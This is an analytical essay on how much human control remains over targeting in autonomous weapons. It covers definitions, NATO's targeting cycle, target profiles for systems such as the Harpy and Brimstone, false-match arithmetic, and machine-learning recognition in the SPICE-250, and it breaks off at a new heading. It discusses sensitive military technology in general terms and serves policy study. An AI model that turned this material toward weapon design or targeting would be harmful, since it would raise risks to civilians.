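# Human control over targeting and goal-setting in autonomous weapons

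## Autonomous weapons and the decisions people make about them

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, finds and attacks a target without anyone approving that particular strike. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. It searches, tracks and fires without input from its operator, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, aircraft, radars and warships, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects that to change as machine learning lets weapons recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings.

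People still decide a great deal before an autonomous weapon is launched. They choose the type of target, program the weapon with a description of it, and limit where and when the weapon may attack. They leave a narrower set of decisions to the weapon, but these include which specific vehicle or radar to hit.

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as Noah Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Tan would update the American definitions, not replace them. Those definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The department calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force on it. An operator is a person who runs the weapon, and activation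 is the point after which the weapon can strike without further human action.

The department also defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, a kind of autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets unprompted but is designed so that its operator can break off an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks, such as a column on a coast road, counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not, so an operator who asks for any tank of that model has not selected a target.

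*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon by how it works. Such a weapon applies force when its sensor readings fit a generalised target profile, which is a set of conditions such as a shape, a heat pattern, a radar signature, or a speed and direction of travel. The user therefore does not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive. Sari also excludes them, arguing that a mine only reacts to whatever sets it off and compares nothing. All of these definitions cover a weapon that flies off and searches for targets, so the dispute over mines matters little for weapons of that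 kind.

### A chosen tank and any tank

Suppose an operator watches a tank through a sight, decides that it is an enemy tank worth hitting, locks a missile's seeker onto it and fires. The missile then steers itself, perhaps with sophisticated software, but it is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. The ICRC agrees that "locking on" to a target someone has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous.

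The operator could instead give a similar missile a description of tanks and send it to search a square ten kilometres across. The operator may have excellent reasons to think there are enemy tanks in the square, but nobody has looked at the particular object the missile finds to check whether it is a tank, whether it is the enemy's, or whether there is a bus next to it. When the operator chooses a specific tank, a person has had the chance to check. Sari similarly points out that an attacker can know that rocket launchers as a class are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

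Some missiles are hard to classify as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. A "lock-on-after-launch" missile switches on its seeker in flight and homes in on what it finds. The U.S. Department of Defense treats it as semi-autonomous if operators use tactics that maximize the chance that only their chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Classification then depends as much on how people fire the missile as on what is inside it. Sari observes that the same missile begins to select targets autonomously if operators loosen the release conditions so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class of targets within a search area. An inspector could not always tell from the hardware alone which kind of weapon it was.

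### Equipment, people and lawful targets

An anti-materiel weapon is designed to destroy or disable equipment, whether or not people are inside. An anti-personnel weapon is designed to attack people directly. The labels describe the type of target a weapon is designed to attack and are a poor guide to who gets hurt, since a tank normally has people in it.

The distinction matters for autonomy because a person's legal status can change within seconds. The ICRC, which wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it. The legal status of equipment is usually more stable, but how much more depends on why the equipment is a lawful target.

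International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. To qualify, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature because they are inherently military. Other objects are civilian until their situation changes. A hill can become a military objective by location. A hotel can become one by use while troops are staying in it, and so can a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. An object can also become one by purpose, which means its intended future use, as with a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.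 Judging purpose requires working out what the enemy plans to do.

Sensor conditions written in advance are poorly suited to facts of this sort. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that targets utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Even these must meet the second part of the test, that attacking them offers a military advantage, and there may be no advantage in hitting a burnt-out tank that still has the shape of a tank.

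The debate usually focuses on civilians, but autonomous weapons can also endanger two other groups. The first is crews, the people in or beside the equipment under attack. They are often lawful targets, but the law protects them once they are *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. The second is the weapon's own operators and the forces fighting beside them. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and it lists coding errors, human mistakes, jamming and decoys among the possible causes of weapon failure.

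### How NATO narrows down a target

In a staffed headquarters, several people choose a target over time. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase cycle, which Sari reads as a series of filters that each reduce the number of things NATO forces might attack.

The North Atlantic Council, the political body in which the member states sit, first approves "target sets", which are broad groups of things that work together or share a task, such as an enemy's air defences. Within those sets, the joint force commander states what the operation is meant to achieve and gives guidance on what must stay off limits.

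In the target development phase, analysts identify particular objects, locate and describe them, and work out what they do for the enemy. Intelligence staff check how accurate the information is. A board chaired by the commander then validates each target, asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and be lawful. Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on how or when to attack them. Protected objects go on a no-strike list.

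In the next two phases, specialists work out which weapon or other action would have the desired effect on each target and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander then approves a prioritised list, which is a formal order to attack. Subordinate commands plan and carry out the missions in phase five. Phase six is an assessment of the results, which informs the decision to strike a target again or take it off the list.

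One more check, which NATO calls positive identification, comes just before the strike. It has to give "reasonable certainty" that an object, defined by its function and location, is a valid military objective. This check is needed to connect the file that the validation board approved, possibly days or weeks earlier, to the physical object the weapon is going to hit.

The six phases are best read as what a good headquarters does when it has time, which armies often lack. For targets that appear late or unexpectedly, NATO uses a compressed process called dynamic targeting, in which staff may apply the same tests in quick succession within one team. When even that is too slow, the people doing the fighting choose targets themselves, and NATO excludes close combat from these procedures.

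Sari thinks a weapon cannot at present do all of this by itself, because a deployed weapon lacks the processing power, the access to wider intelligence and the ability to judge whether a source is reliable. The most commonly cited counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone reportedly used in Libya in March 2020, which a United Nations panel credited with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari answers that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone did any target development, quality control or validation on board. That seems a fair reading, since "find" covers only the last filter or two.

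### Six decisions

Six things have to be settled before a strike. The list below simplifies NATO's phases and Sari's account of who does what, though neither sets it out in quite this form. In the example used here, a commander needs aircraft to cross a defended valley.

1. Purpose: what the attack is for. Here, it is to let the aircraft through.
2. Target category: what kind of object to attack. The staff settle on air-defence radars, and lawyers confirm that these are military objectives.
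3. Target profile: which sensor readings will count as such a radar, and how close the match has to be.
4. Area and time: where the weapon may attack, and for how long.
5. Individual object: this radar, on this ridge.
6. Moment of strike: when the force lands, and so the last chance to hold off.

The table compares a guided missile, which an operator has locked onto a chosen target, and a weapon that searches for any target in a category.

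| Decision | Guided missile, chosen target | Weapon that searches |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Commander | Commander |
| Target category | Commander and staff | Commander and staff |
| Target profile | Operator recognises the object; the seeker only has to keep hold of it | Engineers and military staff, before launch |
| Area and time | Operator, by picking an object in a known place | Commander and operator, as outer limits |
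| Individual object | Operator | Weapon |
| Moment of strike | Operator, by firing | Weapon |

The two kinds of weapon differ in the row for the individual object. The U.S. Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to automate the timing of its fire as long as an operator keeps control over which targets it attacks, so the moment of strike does not distinguish the two. An operator-supervised weapon belongs in the right-hand column, although a person can still call off its attack.

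"Decision" is a loose word for what happens inside the machine. The ICRC objects to it, arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The objection is sound as a point about responsibility, but at launch nobody has picked the particular object the weapon will attack.

Israel's Harpy, an armed drone that circles an area looking for radar emissions and destroys itself in the strike, fits the right-hand column almost exactly. Other weapons can change columns. The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided munition with automatic target recognition, and in ordinary use an operator assigns each one its target. Sari reports that the manufacturer, Rafael, left it to the buyer's policy and rules of engagement whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. Rafael also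 says that the weapon learns the characteristics of its targets before the strike. Sari is cautious about what this implies, but if the software adjusts the features in the target profile, or how certain a match must be, then part of the third decision has also moved to the machine.

Even in the left-hand column, an operator may be approving a computer's suggestion. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data to propose targets to analysts. It applies no force itself, so it is decision-support software and not an autonomous weapon. But Sari notes that such tools can reduce the human role to confirming what the machine has proposed. Because the table shows only who holds each decision, it doesn't capture how much thought went into it.

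The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when a target can be verified. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can only do so before activation. Users therefore have to judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target concerns the specific object under attack, so nobody can complete it until that object has been found. Sari's account of how verification works is hard to rebut, but accepting it means accepting that some of the verification happens inside the weapon, which the ICRC wants to rule out. Under the ICRC's approach, human control depends almost entirely on how narrowly people define the target category, the target profile, the area and the time.

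### Three meanings of "goal"

People who write about autonomous weapons use the word "goal" to mean at least three things, and arguments about whether a weapon can have its own goals go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

A commander's goal is a task that a person assigns, such as destroying the air-defence radars in a particular valley before the aircraft arrive. It combines the purpose with the target category and the limits.

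An objective function is a formula whose value a planning or learning program is built to maximise or minimise. An engineer writes it, often long before anyone knows where it will be used. A program that plans routes for a group of drones might score each plan by the number of radars it is likely to destroy, minus a penalty for each drone lost. The commander may never see this formula, and it can omit things the commander takes for granted. If it contains no term for friendly vehicles near the radars, the program will rank its plans without accounting for the risk to those vehicles.

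A learned goal is an outcome that a trained system reliably pursues, whether or not its designers specified it. People have to infer it from what the system does across many situations, so it is much harder to establish than an assigned task or a line of code.

A weapon can have one of these without the others. The Harpy compares radar emissions with a stored library and dives on a match. It carries out a commander's task, which doesn't require a learned goal. Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. That assumption is about who assigns the task, and it leaves open what a system might learn in training. The U.S. Department of Defense requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the ICRC worries about machine-learning weapons whose functioning changes after activation. Both concerns are about behaviour,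 and surprising behaviour often has a more ordinary explanation than a new goal. If a weapon hits a bus because its software classified the bus as a troop carrier, that is a recognition error, and the weapon is still carrying out the task the commander set.

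## How a target is described to a weapon

Before a weapon can search for an "enemy tank" or a "hostile radar", people have to turn the phrase into conditions that a sensor can measure. These conditions make up the target profile, and the weapon strikes whatever meets them. Engineers use features that tanks tend to have, such as a certain outline and a hot engine, as a stand-in, because sensors can't directly measure whether an object is a tank or whether it belongs to the enemy.

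In a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons, Richard Moyes explains target profiles using landmines, which have simple ones. A common kind of anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above about 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above about 150. The mines are designed for soldiers or vehicles, but a farmer or a cow can also set them off. Researchers at Loughborough University, working for the charity Landmine Action, found that a skipping child can easily press down with more than 150 kilograms. A child who sets off an anti-vehicle mine is a false match, meaning something that meets the target profile but is not an intended target.

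Weapons that search for vehicles, radars or ships need more detailed target profiles, but the principle has changed little since engineers invented automatic target recognition software in the 1970s. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, explains that the software checks whether an incoming signal matches a template in its library. The criteria are often crude. Most systems recognise tanks by their shape and height, submarines by their sound, and missiles by their speed or radio emissions. People choose these features, whereas a neural network extracts its own from example images. In 2017 SIPRI found that the software in existing weapons could not learn new signatures after launch.

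Kongsberg, the manufacturer of Norway's Naval Strike Missile, says that operators photograph ships and convert the images, partly automatically, into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models for the missile's target library. In flight, an infrared seeker detects particular features of a ship, and software uses them to identify the ship's class. Kongsberg says the chance of accidentally attacking a civilian ship is close to zero. This is not a measured rate, and SIPRI reports it as the company's claim.

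### The Harpy from launch to impact

The Harpy is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area while it searches for a target. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it as "fully autonomous and independent" in the brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025). Israel developed it after the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces had great success against air defences with decoy drones and missiles that home in on radar transmissions. An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and its transmissions reveal its position.

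People do most of the describing before launch. Commanders and lawyers decide that hostile air-defence radars are a permitted category of target. Specialists assemble a library of known radars' signatures, which typically include frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. Someone also sets how certain a match must be. Operators then program the area in which the Harpy may attack and the route to it, and they can set rules for which kinds of radar to prioritise. They do not need to know where any radar is, or even whether there is one in the area.

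After launch, the Harpy flies to the area by satellite navigation or along the programmed route. SIPRI reports that the seeker switches on only when the weapon arrives, so a radar it passes on the way should not set off an attack. The weapon then circles and searches for transmissions, and the software compares any that the seeker detects with the library. If nothing in the library matches closely enough, the search continues. If several radars match, the priority rules determine which one to attack. If the weapon does not find the preferred type, it is supposed to move on to secondary targets.

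Once it has a match, the Harpy dives at the source of the transmission without anyone confirming the target. Sari reports, from the manufacturer's description, that the weapon automatically aborts the attack if the radar goes silent before impact. The Harpy identifies its target only by the transmission, so it has nothing to match once the transmission stops. Crews can therefore save a radar by switching it off, but they then can't use it to guide missiles at aircraft, which may be all the attacker wanted.

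The American HARM missile also homes in on radar transmissions, but its operator normally fires it at a particular radar, which it has only a short flight to find. Sari cites a search time of two and a half hours for the Harpy, and SIPRI gives nine hours for a later version, the Harpy NG. Even if both weapons used identical technology to recognise radars, the Harpy would rely far more on its target profile, because no operator has picked out a radar for it to find.

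Sari places the Harpy at the cautious end of autonomous weapons. Commanders define the target category as radars that emit certain signals, and the weapon confirms a target by those same signals, so it needs no further judgement about what the object is. This reasoning is persuasive for identifying an air-defence radar, but less so for establishing that the radar is hostile. Both sides in a war may own the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with some Soviet designs, and radars of the same model transmit very similar signals. The weapon's signal library can then describe only a type of radar, so people have to ensure that the target is hostile by sending the weapon to an area where only the enemy is using that type. The signal also doesn't show what is parked next to the radar.

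It is hard to say how armed forces have used the Harpy. SIPRI reports that the original Harpy has no mode other than full autonomy, while the Harpy NG and the related Harop also have a mode in which an operator can call off the attack. But Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, consider it unclear whether anyone has fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. IAI advertises "unmatched mission success in combat" without naming a battle. The Harpy is therefore better evidence that armed forces can buy a fully autonomous weapon than that they have been willing to use one autonomously.

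SIPRI also found that users seemed to reserve full autonomy for attacks on air defences. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, they apparently preferred to keep an operator watching through the weapon's cameras. A tank doesn't broadcast a signal that identifies its model, so a weapon has to recognise it by features it shares with other vehicles.

### Heat, sound and radar reflections

Sensor-fuzed anti-armour munitions were an early attempt to solve that problem. An artillery shell or a bomb releases them over an area, and each one scans the ground below and fires downwards if it detects an object that matches its target profile. Examples include the SMArt 155, the BONUS and the "skeet" munitions of the American BLU-108. Their sensors measure heat and shape, and the profile describes a typical armoured fighting vehicle. Each munition scans a small patch of ground for only seconds, so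 it encounters few objects.

Some of those objects could be civilian. A commentary on the Convention on Cluster Munitions edited by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen (2010), which Article 36 quotes, notes that these munitions detect only a certain combination of heat and shape and do not distinguish military objects from civilian ones. According to the commentary, nobody outside the programmes knows what analysis, if any, has compared that combination with objects in common civilian use. A bus or a tractor with a warm engine might match, depending on details of the profile that are not public.

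The American CAPTOR naval mine identifies its targets by sound. It sits on a tether above the seabed, compares the noises around it with stored submarine signatures and launches a torpedo when it finds a match. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report of an expert meeting, one speaker explains that submarines and ships sound different, and that well-developed signature libraries would help to protect civilian ships from such mines. In a separate discussion of whether the sea is less cluttered than land, a participant noted that the sea contains more and more civilian objects, including scientific and industrial vehicles.

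The speaker's point is convincing for large merchant ships, which sound little like a submarine, but less convincing for a neutral country's submarine of the same class as the enemy's. Nobody can contact a CAPTOR after laying it, or correct its library. A signature that fitted only enemy submarines in spring would still trigger an attack in summer if a neutral navy sent the same class through the area. The speaker said that, to reduce the risk, states tell other states where they have laid such mines.

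Operators of Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can assign it a search area instead of a specific target. The missile then looks for armoured vehicles by the way they reflect its radar signal. SIPRI, citing a defence website, reports that the radar images are detailed enough for the missile to reject buses, cars and buildings. It probably rejects buses because they don't match its target profile, not because its software recognises them as buses, since SIPRI says elsewhere that target recognition systems ignore whatever does not match. If so, its ability to reject buses does not guarantee that it will reject a bulldozer or a combine harvester, which may reflect radar more as a tank does.

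Friendly armoured vehicles are a more certain source of false matches. SIPRI says that the operator has to assess the risk of hitting friendly forces or civilians in the search area before launching Brimstone, which suggests that its radar can't reliably distinguish them from targets. Operators can also guide the missile with a laser, in which case a person picks the target.

According to these accounts, none of the four weapons measures which side an object belongs to. CAPTOR could in principle come closest. Article 36 notes that a profile built from the sounds of individual enemy ships would match few other things, because it would describe particular vessels rather than a class. But someone would have to record each ship beforehand, and the weapon would miss any unrecorded ones.

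### Match thresholds and the errors on either side

A sensor reading almost never fits a stored template exactly. A tank may be half under a tree, and a submarine makes different noises at different speeds. Recognition software therefore usually calculates how closely the reading fits, and people set a threshold above which it counts as a match.

If the threshold is too strict, the weapon passes over real targets, and if it is too loose, the weapon attacks things that merely resemble them. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. The choice of features involves the same trade-off. Article 36 gives the example of a profile based on the heat of vehicle engines in general. A weapon with that profile would rarely miss an armoured vehicle with its engine running, but it would be dangerous anywhere near civilian traffic.

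A single accuracy figure does not show how often a weapon misses a real target and how often it mistakes something else for one. In 2003 Russia told government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that modern anti-vehicle mines had fuzes that could classify an object "with a probability exceeding 0.95". The remaining errors, up to 5%, could be tanks that drive over the mine unharmed or buses that set it off.

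A commander who knows how often a weapon misses targets and how often it falsely matches other objects still cannot tell how often its matches will be right, because that also depends on what share of the objects are targets. Suppose the weapon's sensor scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are targets. If it detects 90% of the targets and falsely matches 1% of the other vehicles, it will match 9 targets and about 10 other vehicles, so only about half of its matches will be right.

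| | Matches | Does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | about 10 | about 980 | 990 |
| All vehicles | about 19 | about 981 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the roughly 19 matches, or 48%, are targets. The weapon rejects 99% of non-targets, but there are so many non-targets that the 1% it wrongly matches outnumber the targets it finds. If the weapon carries one warhead, comes across the vehicles in random order and strikes the first match, it is slightly more likely to hit a non-target than a target.

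In general, if there are T targets and N other objects, and the weapon detects a share d of the targets and falsely matches a share f of the other objects, the share of its matches that are correct is dT / (dT + fN). If the false-match rate in the example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the weapon would produce about one false match instead of ten, and nine of its roughly ten matches, or 90%, would be correct.

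A stricter threshold alone would not normally achieve this improvement, because the weapon would also detect fewer targets. Suppose it reduced false matches to 0.1% but detection to 60%. Six of about seven matches would then be right, or 86%, but the weapon would miss four of the ten targets. To cut false matches tenfold and still find nine targets, the weapon would need a better sensor or a more distinctive feature to look for.

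The rates in the example are invented, and manufacturers seldom publish real ones. But a system that is highly accurate in tests can still be wrong in most of its matches. At the same ICRC meeting, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti illustrated the limits of image recognition with a program that detects a cat in 99% of pictures that contain one and in 2% of pictures that do not. If those rates applied to the 1,000 vehicles in the example, only a third of the matches would be correct.

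The share of a weapon's matches that are correct depends as much on the mix of objects in the area as on the weapon. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, the original weapon, with its 1% false-match rate, would produce 450 correct matches and 5 false ones, so 99% of its matches would be right. The same arithmetic explains the cluster-munitions commentary's remark that an attack with sensor-fuzed munitions is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a town where military and civilian vehicles mix. Article 36 similarly observes that the chance of hitting a military vehicle with a single shot may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around. A commander therefore needs a decent estimate of what is in the area, as well as the weapon's test results.

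The example simplifies in at least two ways. First, it treats the false-match rate as fixed, but SIPRI, drawing on a 2011 review by J. Ratches, reports that false detections rise significantly in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. A rate measured on a clear day at a test range may be far too low for a village in the rain. Second, it spreads false matches evenly over the other vehicles, but they are likely to cluster. If one model of tractor resembles a tank to the sensor, most tractors of that model will match, and the same tractor may match every time the weapon scans it. So even if the average rate across a country is tiny, the rate in a farming district at harvest time could be disastrously high.

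### Target profiles as something to regulate

Article 36 argues that rules on autonomous weapons should be built around the target profile. Diplomats have disagreed for years about where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins, and about whether the subject includes existing weapons. A rule about target profiles would apply however these questions are settled, because any weapon that uses sensor readings to find and strike targets must have a profile, however simple or advanced the weapon is. The rule would also cover a system whose sensor, computer and warhead are on three different vehicles. It would not affect civilian technology, because a civilian robot has no target profile.

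Moyes also thinks that the profile turns a human intention into a technical fact. A commander who knows what meets the profile can predict roughly what the weapon will do in a given place, but knowing only what the designers meant it to hit is not enough. Suppose engineers test an engine-heat profile on armoured vehicles alone and tell the commander that the weapon targets armoured vehicles. The statement may fit every test result, but the commander would not learn from it that lorries also meet the profile.

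Governments have negotiated over a target profile before, although they did not use that term. They discussed how sensitive the fuze of an anti-vehicle mine may be, because a fuze that is too sensitive turns the weapon into an anti-personnel mine in practice.

Article 36 suggests several possible rules. States could ban profiles that represent people, and profiles that the weapon creates or changes during use. They could require users to understand what fits a profile, including things that are not military objectives. If a profile fits both civilian and military objects, states could ban the weapon's use where the two mix, or allow it there only after measures to keep civilians out. Bode and Watts also call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would limit other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

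The rule on mixed areas is hard to apply. Almost any profile will match some civilian object some of the time, so a strict reading would rule out nearly every weapon of this kind wherever there are civilians. A looser reading needs a tolerable rate of false matches, and Article 36 does not propose one. The base-rate example suggests that no single rate would work everywhere, since whether 1% is acceptable depends on where the weapon is used.

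The duty to understand a profile is also hard to verify. Article 36 accepts that a commander need only understand the practical consequences of the sensor values, not the values themselves. That understanding depends on how well the profile was tested, and outsiders have little means of checking the tests. SIPRI notes that data for training and testing target recognition software is often classified. Signature libraries are easy to replace, and Article 36 would allow changes between missions if someone has approved the new profile for that weapon and the commander understands it. This is sensible for the user but makes any treaty harder to enforce, because an inspector who examined a weapon would know little about a library loaded the next day. National reviews of new weapons could cover profiles, but each state conducts its own and assesses the weapon only against existing law.

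Some governments and engineers hope to make profiles safer by adding exceptions, so that a weapon attacks a vehicle unless it detects, for example, a medical emblem nearby. Article 36 is wary of this. The law requires attackers to presume that an object is civilian when in doubt, whereas a list of exceptions protects only what the sensor can recognise. Ambulances come in many shapes, and mud can hide a red cross. Commanders might also feel free to use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. These are better reasons for not relying on an exception than for leaving it out, since a weapon that spares some ambulances is better than one that spares none, if people use both with the same caution. Article 36 has fewer objections to a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is relatively controlled and aircraft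 are easy to recognise on radar.

Rules on target profiles cannot regulate these weapons on their own, and Article 36 does not claim that they can. A profile does not determine how large an area the weapon searches, how long it stays active, how many times it strikes or how big the explosion is, so the paper proposes separate duties to control those. A ban on profiles of people would also do little to protect a tank's crew, because it would still allow a profile that describes only the tank. Moyes explicitly distinguishes objecting to weapons that identify people as targets from objecting to every weapon whose strikes harm people.

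## Recognising vehicles with machine learning

Engineers who write a signature library by hand know what the weapon will look for, because they chose it. With machine learning, people collect pictures of vehicles and label each one, and a training program finds features that separate the labels. The resulting target profile exists only as a very large set of numbers inside a neural network, and even the people who built the network can't read those numbers as a description of a tank.

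### Training on labelled pictures

Before software can learn to recognise vehicles, people have to mark each vehicle in the training images and label it, for example as a "tank" or "lorry". Ukraine's defence ministry built a collection of such images, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers. In 2022 no commercial software could classify Russian equipment in drone footage, so a team called Avengers, which had begun as a group of volunteers, wrote labelling rules covering things such as image resolution and season. Outsiders helped to apply them. Companies now sell labelled footage too. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the American firm Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000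 hours of labelled combat footage from Ukraine to its library.

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, and ends with a raw score for each label. A common formula turns the raw scores z into shares that add up to 1:

share for label i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + ... + e^(z_n))

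Suppose there are three labels, and a picture gets raw scores of 3 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "car", which convert to shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The training program looks up the label that a person gave the picture and calculates a penalty, usually minus the natural logarithm of that label's share. The penalty is 0.17 if the picture shows a tank and 2.17 if it shows a lorry. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more pictures. The weights start out random, but after enough adjustments the network usually gives the training pictures the right labels.

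People choose the labels, the pictures and the penalty, but the adjustments determine the features. The network may come to respond to gun barrels if they are a good way to tell tanks from lorries, or to mud if most of the tank pictures also show churned mud and most of the lorry pictures show roads. The penalty does not distinguish a sensible feature from an accidental one if both predict the label.

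Engineers can catch some of this by testing the network on pictures it has never processed. Avengers has a separate validation set for this. For a network that detects a particular Russian tank, the set includes the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. The results show how often the network is wrong on pictures like these, but not which features it relies on or what else would trigger a detection.

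When a weapon uses a trained network, its operators define a label, and training determines which sensor data fits that label. This only partly matches the common assumption, described by Sari, that autonomous weapons compare sensor data with a profile their operators have defined in advance. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. That standard is harder to meet with a trained network than with a list of radar frequencies, though a user could still learn a good deal about the network's behaviour from broad testing.

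### From a score to a strike

On a drone, the network processes video, often at 30 or more frames a second. For each frame it produces boxes, labels and scores. Ordinary, human-written code then checks whether each label is on the list of permitted targets and whether its score clears the threshold. The code may also require the match to persist over several frames. Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off between missed targets and false matches as in older weapons.

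The code can then draw the box on the operator's screen and wait for approval, or pass it straight to a tracking program. The tracker follows that patch of the image from frame to frame while a guidance program steers the drone towards it. So a drone that suggests targets and one that selects them may have the same camera and network, and their code may differ only by a single instruction to wait for a person.

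The network's score for a label is not the probability that the label is right. In the three-label example, the network would have to split 100% between tank, lorry and car even if the object were a combine harvester. Practical systems usually have a way to reject an object that fits no label, but engineers have to train that ability with examples too, and they can't collect examples of everything a drone might fly over.

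The list of labels also matters, because a network that has learned to recognise civilian cars is probably less likely to call one an armoured vehicle. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a recognition module. CSIS reports that the module's network, trained on publicly available data, can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. CSIS calls all of these "target types", though that needn't mean operators intend to attack them all.

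Ukrainian developers mostly train small networks for narrow jobs, because these run on cheap chips and, in their experience, analyse drone footage more accurately than one large network. A drone manufacturer can ask the ministry for footage that matches its camera and usual flying height. Training on matching footage is a sensible way to get good results in the expected conditions, but it probably makes a network more dependent on them.

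### The SPICE-250

Rafael's SPICE-250 is a glide bomb with a 75-kilogram warhead and a range of 100 kilometres. Rafael's marketing chief, Gideon Weiss, calls it "the first AI weapon" in FlightGlobal's *Rafael's latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence*. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as AI, since weapons had already used stored templates to recognise targets for decades. The SPICE-250 uses both the older method and machine learning, which makes the difference between them unusually easy to see.

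The older method is scene matching. Janes explains that the bomb compares the live image from its seeker with reference data stored in its memory. This works for fixed targets. The reference data only has to show how one particular place should look, not what bunkers look like in general. The method fails if the target is a lorry that has driven away, so in June 2019 Rafael announced that it had added automatic target recognition.

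According to *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019), the pilot chooses a target type during the flight and allocates a target to each SPICE-250 bomb. The bombs fly near their targets using inertial navigation, which works out position from the bomb's own movements. They then search for their targets with the recognition software and home in, either autonomously or with a person involved.

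The software matches what the seeker detects against characteristics it has learned from data and three-dimensional models that people load into the bomb. According to Weiss, quoted in C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), the bomb is supposed to separate a target convoy from other vehicles it has "learned" to ignore. Weiss also said that the algorithm is "indifferent to the actual data" and that recognition becomes more robust as the data become more representative of the target. If someone labelled school buses as troop carriers, the algorithm would presumably learn that just as readily.

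Rafael's announcement says that the bomb learns the characteristics of its targets "ahead of the strike". Weiss's account suggests that it learns these when people prepare the software and data, and that it does not change its target profile in flight. If so, people would still approve the data and the label, but not the individual features.

A vehicle can move a long way between being allocated as a target and being hit. Even at an airliner's speed of about 800 km/h, a bomb takes seven and a half minutes to fly 100 kilometres, and a lorry driving at 50 km/h covers about 6 kilometres in that time. When the bomb arrives, several vehicles of the chosen type may be nearby, and neither account explains how the bomb would tell which one the pilot meant. If the data link is working, the pilot can watch the video and abort or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact. Otherwise the software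 may have to choose among similar vehicles, even if it has no permission to attack a secondary target.

Rafael lets users decide whether the bomb may attack a secondary target, and Weiss told C4ISRNET that users would also decide how to set the recognition probabilities. This policy makes sense because a manufacturer doesn't know where its customers will fight or what their governments will permit, and a switch to a secondary target that is reasonable in an empty desert could be reckless on a busy road.

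The policy is also convenient because it leaves the hardest choice to the buyer. But users can choose a sensible threshold only if they know how often the bomb makes mistakes at each setting. Weiss said that flight tests had "proven the robustness" of the recognition software, but gave no error rate.

### Drones that follow a pilot's choice

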